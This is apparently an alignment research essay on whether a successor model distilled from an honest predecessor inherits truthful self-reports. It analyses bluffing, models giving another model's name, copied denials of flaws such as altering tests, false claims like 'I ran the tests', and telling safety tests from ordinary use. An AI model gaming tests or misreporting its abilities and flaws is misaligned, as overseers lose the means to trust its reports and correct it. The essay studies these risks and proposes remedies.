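On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning, but the feedback on the student's text comes from the teacher's probabilities, which depend on what the teacher knows.

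Suppose the student is asked about the Han Solo film and begins to write "I don't know". The teacher has learned the title, so it gives this reply almost no probability, and training pushes the student away from it. If the student writes "Rogue One" instead, the teacher gives that title a low probability and favours "Solo". The student may learn this title, but training on either reply does not teach it to abstain when it lacks a fact. In the Breeders' Cup case, the student writes "Churchill Downs" and the teacher, which has not learned the answer, favours "I don't know".

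The form of the loss can even increase bluffing. In mix (a) of the 100-question example, a student copying the teacher's text learned to answer its unknown questions with a probability of 82%, the share that the teacher could answer. Now suppose the teacher gives 99% probability to answering when it knows and 99% to abstaining when it does not, and the student minimises reverse KL divergence, the loss in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. If training reaches the minimum, the student's odds of answering are

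(0.99 / 0.01)^(0.82 − 0.18) ≈ 19 to 1,

or a probability of about 95%. Writing its own text has made this student more likely to bluff, because reverse KL favours the response that the teacher gives most often.

On-policy distillation does correct a different fault, which is that a student that copies finished texts never sees how to continue after its own mistakes. An on-policy teacher can respond to those mistakes as the student makes them. This helps the student learn to reason or write code, and a developer can keep that benefit without letting the teacher decide whether the student should answer. Zhang and colleagues did this for confidence scores by replacing the teacher's number with the student's own success rate. For abstention, the corresponding step would be to have a checker score the student's choice between answering and saying "I don't know", and to use the teacher's probabilities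 only for the reasoning that leads to that choice.

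## What follows for a successor trained on an honest predecessor's outputs?

Some plans for making advanced AI safe rely on AI systems to help build the next ones. If developers manage to build one honest system, it could help them build a successor, a later system trained wholly or partly on the first one's outputs. They hope the successor will also be honest and report any remaining faults so that they can correct them. The mismatch argument casts doubt on this hope, because a successor can copy every true statement its predecessor made and still misreport its own state.

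Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) gives the best-known version of the hope. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible system will become more corrigible over time, and that corrigibility therefore "marks out a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes".

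Christiano starts from the idea that an AI system will generally prefer to build systems that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will persist or grow. A corrigible system instead prefers to build systems that share its overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer wants that approximation to improve. Christiano compares a series of such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. He concedes that some small changes could still cause a fall, and that corrigibility learned in training may not be reliable.

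Christiano's claim is about what the predecessor wants and tries to build. He doesn't assume that the predecessor builds its successor by training it to copy transcripts. The mismatch argument therefore applies only to that one common method and doesn't contradict his account of the predecessor's motives.

Later versions of the hope depend more on self-report. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen, a critic of the idea, quotes Christiano's remark that "honestly tell me what's going on" seems to get at the core of corrigibility. Gillen also describes a weaker version, in which the AI doesn't look for flaws in itself but will truthfully report any it has noticed if asked. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a scenario in which corrigibility passes from one generation of AI to the next and improves along the way. *Training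 AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* claims that truth-seeking will carry over to much harder tasks, provided the agents don't start out badly misaligned and can maintain their alignment.

### Copying the words without the rule

An honest predecessor follows the rule of reporting its own state, but its outputs show only what that rule produces for one system. A successor that learns the rule will give different reports wherever its own state differs. If it learns the outputs instead, it will keep describing its predecessor's state as its own.

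The harm from bluffing depends on what the statement is about. A successor that copies "The film is called *Solo*" without having stored the fact is bluffing, but the user still gets the right title and can look it up.

A copied "I can" may be false of the successor, just as a copied "I don't know" may be. If the predecessor can run code and truthfully writes "I ran the tests and they passed," a successor that can't run code can learn to write the same sentence. A successor with a search tool can also learn to refuse requests that its predecessor refused because it truly had no internet access. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, list false claims of ability as one kind of confusion a model can have about itself. Their example is a general-purpose model that claims it can make medical diagnoses, though they don't name a real model that did so.

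The successor has at least a chance of learning when to claim knowledge. Its predecessor answers some questions and abstains on others. If the two systems know much the same things, the successor can learn from thousands of these examples to answer when it has the fact stored and abstain when it doesn't.

An honest predecessor's answers about its own identity and flaws don't vary. It has one name, and it either has a particular flaw or doesn't. If it lacks the flaw, it always answers "no" when asked about it. A successor trained on those answers could learn to report whether it has the flaw itself or to always write "no", because both rules fit the answers equally well. It might still apply a general habit of honest self-report learned from other topics, but these answers alone would not teach it to.

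### Models that give another model's name

A model's name is the easiest of these claims to check. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports a test of 190 models on eight short questions such as "Who are you?", each asked five times in eight languages, for 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but a model can do this even if it rarely errs. With an error rate of three in a thousand, it has a 62% chance of at least one error in 320 independent answers. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, while the share across all models was about 8%, so a minority of models produced most of the errors.

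*Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replied to "hi" by introducing itself as Anthropic's Claude. In the larger test, 95–100% of the wrong names given by three Kimi versions were Claude, as one would expect from a student model trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot AI and two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, and claims that about 24,000 accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

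However, a wrong name doesn't prove that a model was trained on another's outputs. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and DeepSeek in another. A commenter on the same post notes that some models trained on text from before 2022, and fine-tuned without a name, claim to be Siri or Alexa. A model that has learned to act as an assistant may take the name of a familiar one from its pre-training text. When the Spark model from the Chinese company iFlytek appeared to name OpenAI as its developer, iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and similarly blamed widely shared training data.

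Li and colleagues tested 27 models, found mistaken identity in seven, and attributed it to hallucination. They concluded that each model was distinct because its outputs differed enough from the others'. This is good evidence against rebranding, but it can't rule out distillation, because a student can learn some of its teacher's answers and still differ from it in most outputs. They also note that developers who deny deriving their models from others have not published substantial evidence to support the denial, so outsiders can seldom settle the cause.

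These tests would also miss most copying within one company, because the larger test counts an answer as correct if it gives the right family name. The closest reported case of a successor using its predecessor's name is GPT-4, which called itself GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in some exchanges that Li and colleagues cite. But this may be because its pre-training text mentioned only the earlier models.

A model has no obvious way to know its own name except by learning it from text. When the researcher behind the smaller test asked Kimi K2.5 about its claim to be Claude, one reply was "I can't actually inspect my own source code or weights". Kimi K2 Thinking wrote more confidently that its identity was a property of its weights and training data and that persuasion could not change it.

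Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, put 16 models under more pressure, using an automated questioner that hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles or pictures and followed up on evasive replies. The models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of the conversations. Another model judged all the replies, but manual checks showed that it didn't consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones. Krishna and Jain describe their results as correlational and not concrete evidence of distillation.

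The rate of direct false claims fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained the newer versions more thoroughly on their identity, but haven't confirmed this. Developers know their model's name, so they can write it into the training answers. They can't train a model to report a flaw this way if they don't know whether the model has it.

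### A copied denial

Suppose developers ask an honest coding system, "Do you ever change the tests to make your code pass?" It doesn't, so it answers "No". A successor trained on that answer may learn to say "No" too, even if it does change the tests.

1. The predecessor lacks the flaw and truthfully denies having it.
2. The successor trains on the predecessor's outputs, which include such denials.
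3. Another part of its training, perhaps reinforcement learning on coding tasks, gives the successor the flaw.
4. The copied answers don't depend on whether the successor has the flaw, so it also answers "No".

The successor can make a false denial without intending to deceive anyone. Its developers have some reason to believe the denial, because they found the same one to be true of the predecessor. It is also harder to catch than a bluff about a film title, since the developers have no answer key and may be asking because they don't know the answer.

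The idea that a successor copies its predecessor's denials is inferred from the mismatch argument and has not been shown by experiment. The mistaken names are only indirect evidence for it. To test it, researchers could give two copies of a model the same known bad habit and train one on denials written by a model without the habit. If that copy admitted the habit less often than the other, copying would be the likely cause.

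A short calculation shows how little a copied denial is worth. Suppose the developers give the successor a 20% chance of having the flaw before they ask. After a denial, the chance is

0.2 × d₁ / (0.2 × d₁ + 0.8 × d₀),

where d₁ is the probability that the successor denies the flaw if it has it, and d₀ the probability that it denies it if it doesn't. A perfectly honest and self-aware successor has a d₁ of zero, so its denial rules the flaw out. A successor that copies the denial either way has equal values of d₁ and d₀, and the chance stays at 20%. With the rates from OpenAI's confession experiment (7% for d₁ and 79% for d₀), a denial would lower the chance to about 2%. Those rates come from errors in single responses, though, so they may not hold for a lasting habit.

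A comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a related problem in which an organisation takes the predecessor's place. Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wants an AI that will honestly say whether Open Philanthropy's forecast of human-level AI by 2050 rests on nothing better than social conformity. The AI can be trained only on material that Open Philanthropy produced. The commenter asks how such an AI could ever report that the forecast is groundless. Here the source is sincerely wrong, whereas in the copied denial the source is right about itself. In both cases, the training text lacks the report that the developers need.

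The mismatch can also run the other way. If the predecessor admits to a flaw that the successor lacks, the successor may copy the admission. A false admission wastes the time of whoever investigates it, and after enough of them the developers may stop taking admissions seriously.

### Larger and smaller successors

The direction of the mismatch depends on whether the successor is more or less capable than its predecessor.

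| Subject of the report | Larger, later successor | Smaller successor |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Withholds facts it has learned | Bluffs about facts it lacks |
| Abilities | Denies abilities it has gained | Claims abilities it has lost |
| Flaws | Denies flaws that came with new abilities | Denies errors its predecessor was able to avoid |

These are tendencies, since each system usually knows some things that the other doesn't.

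For the larger successor, copied statements about abilities matter most. The predecessor's outputs might include the true statement that it can't tell a safety test from ordinary use. If the successor can tell them apart but copies the statement, developers who believe it will trust test results that they should doubt.

### Several generations

The predecessor in this argument is honest, but a successor that copies it may not be. If a dishonest successor becomes the next teacher, the premise of an honest teacher no longer holds.

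Suppose that a system can report many yes-or-no facts about itself, and that a random 10% of these facts change from each generation to the next. Each successor copies the previous system's reports exactly. A report is then false if it was true and the fact changed, or if it was already false and the fact stayed the same. If *m* is the share of false reports, then

new *m* = 0.1 × (1 − *m*) + 0.9 × *m* = 0.1 + 0.8 × *m*.

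Now suppose testers find and correct half of the false reports in each generation before the next one copies them. This halves the new *m* every time.

| Generations after the honest system | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reports, no correction | 10% | 18% | 24% | 34% | 45% |
| False reports, half corrected | 5% | 7% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Without correction, the share approaches 50%, where a report carries no information about the system that makes it. Each generation's reports still describe the first system. Abstentions can persist in the same way. A third-generation system trained on text up to 2024 might say it doesn't know a film from 2018, because the first system's training text ended in 2016.

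The rates are invented, but the two rows differ because copying does not tend to restore honesty after an error, and this also applies to Christiano's ravine. Something has to correct the reports in every generation, and it has to find the false ones without asking the system. Flaws that nobody can test go uncorrected, so the upper row applies to them.

### Can honesty itself pass to the successor?

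A successor may learn general dispositions from its predecessor's outputs as well as the statements they contain, and honesty might be one of those dispositions. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) provides evidence that dispositions can transfer through answers unrelated to them.

Both teachers came from the same model, Qwen3-32B (2025). One was trained to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it, using 22 short scenarios that ended in a decision. On a separate test of such decisions, the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm 25% of the time and the harm-avoiding teacher 56%. The two scored almost the same on general exam questions.

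Both teachers then answered ordinary questions in science, technology and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, and trained smaller models from other families or generations on those answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

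Small choices of wording carried part of the signal. At about 2% of the positions in a response, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of the training loss reduced the difference between the two students from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not remove the difference in any of the nine combinations tested.

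Students also picked up the teacher's disposition when they wrote the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. In this on-policy version, Granite avoided harm 42.5% of the time with the harm-avoiding teacher and 33.4% with the harm-accepting one. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 35.8% and 28.4%. With an unmodified teacher, Qwen2.5 avoided harm 35.5% of the time, so almost all of the difference between its two figures came from the harm-accepting teacher.

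The effect was weaker when the teachers came from a Mistral model, and one of the three students then showed little difference. It also didn't consistently change how often students complied with harmful requests. The teachers were deliberately given strongly opposed dispositions, so a typical predecessor may pass on less.

These results are partly encouraging for anyone hoping to train an honest successor. If a model can pick up an inclination to avoid harm from correct answers about chemistry, it might pick up a habit of candour in the same way. But Tang and Yen didn't test honesty, and an honest self-report has to change with the system that makes it, whereas avoiding harm calls for much the same choice from every system in the same situation. A successor could inherit a readiness to talk about its flaws and still describe its predecessor's flaws instead of its own.

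A successor can pick up a flaw from its predecessor's answers even when those answers are correct and look harmless. This is worrying if the predecessor hasn't detected the flaw, because then even an honest predecessor can't report it.

### What an honest predecessor can do about it

A successor may be very similar to its predecessor, in which case most of the self-reports it copies will be true. A large overlap in what the two models know also helps the successor learn when to answer factual questions, as in the 100-question example. Similarity helps less with flaws. Developers want a successor to differ from its predecessor, and any new flaws it has are ones the predecessor lacked. Even if 99% of the copied self-reports are true, the false ones will include denials of those new flaws.

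A better reply is that the predecessor can help without being copied. If it understands the mismatch argument, it can warn developers not to train the successor on its statements about itself. It can also test the successor and write answers that fit the results, as in the student-specific labelling described earlier. This is closer to Christiano's original picture, in which a corrigible system designs its successor with the overseer's wishes in mind.

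Language models can learn to judge quite reliably whether two texts mean the same thing. Goldberg proposed using such a model during reinforcement learning to score another model's answers by comparing them with trusted human ones. A predecessor could similarly compare a successor's statement that it never alters tests with a log of what the successor did. The score would then depend on the successor's own behaviour, whether or not the predecessor also altered tests.

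AI systems already do some of this work. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to correct one alignment failure in another model. They search the literature and propose a method, and an objective benchmark measures whether the fix works. Anthropic distinguishes this from tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. A copied denial is easiest to correct when a benchmark for the flaw exists, but then developers have less need to rely on what the successor says about it.

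Developers can also use later training to correct problems that remain after a successor learns to copy its predecessor's outputs. The confession training described in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* would tie the successor's reports to its own conduct, which copying doesn't do.

But later training may remove only part of an inherited disposition. Tang and Yen gave the same preference training for safety to students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the unmodified teacher. All of the students then avoided harm more often. The difference between the two Granite students shrank from 17 to 7 points, but the difference for Qwen2.5 fell only from 15 to 13. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data had the opposite effect, and every student then avoided harm less than 8% of the time.

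None of these remedies fixes flaws that appear only in untested conditions. Gillen compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders can fix every leak they see, but to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. A truthful AI may be no better than its developers at predicting what will change when its successor gains more autonomy. Training against each fault that testers notice can also teach a system to pass the tests without fixing the underlying cause.

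Gillen considers this way of developing advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail". He bases that on examining hypothetical designs for flaws that testing would miss, and acknowledges that this search could lead him to overestimate the risk. The mismatch argument adds a problem that could arise sooner. Gillen's truthful AI at least reports the flaws it has noticed, whereas a successor that has copied its predecessor's denials may not report even those.
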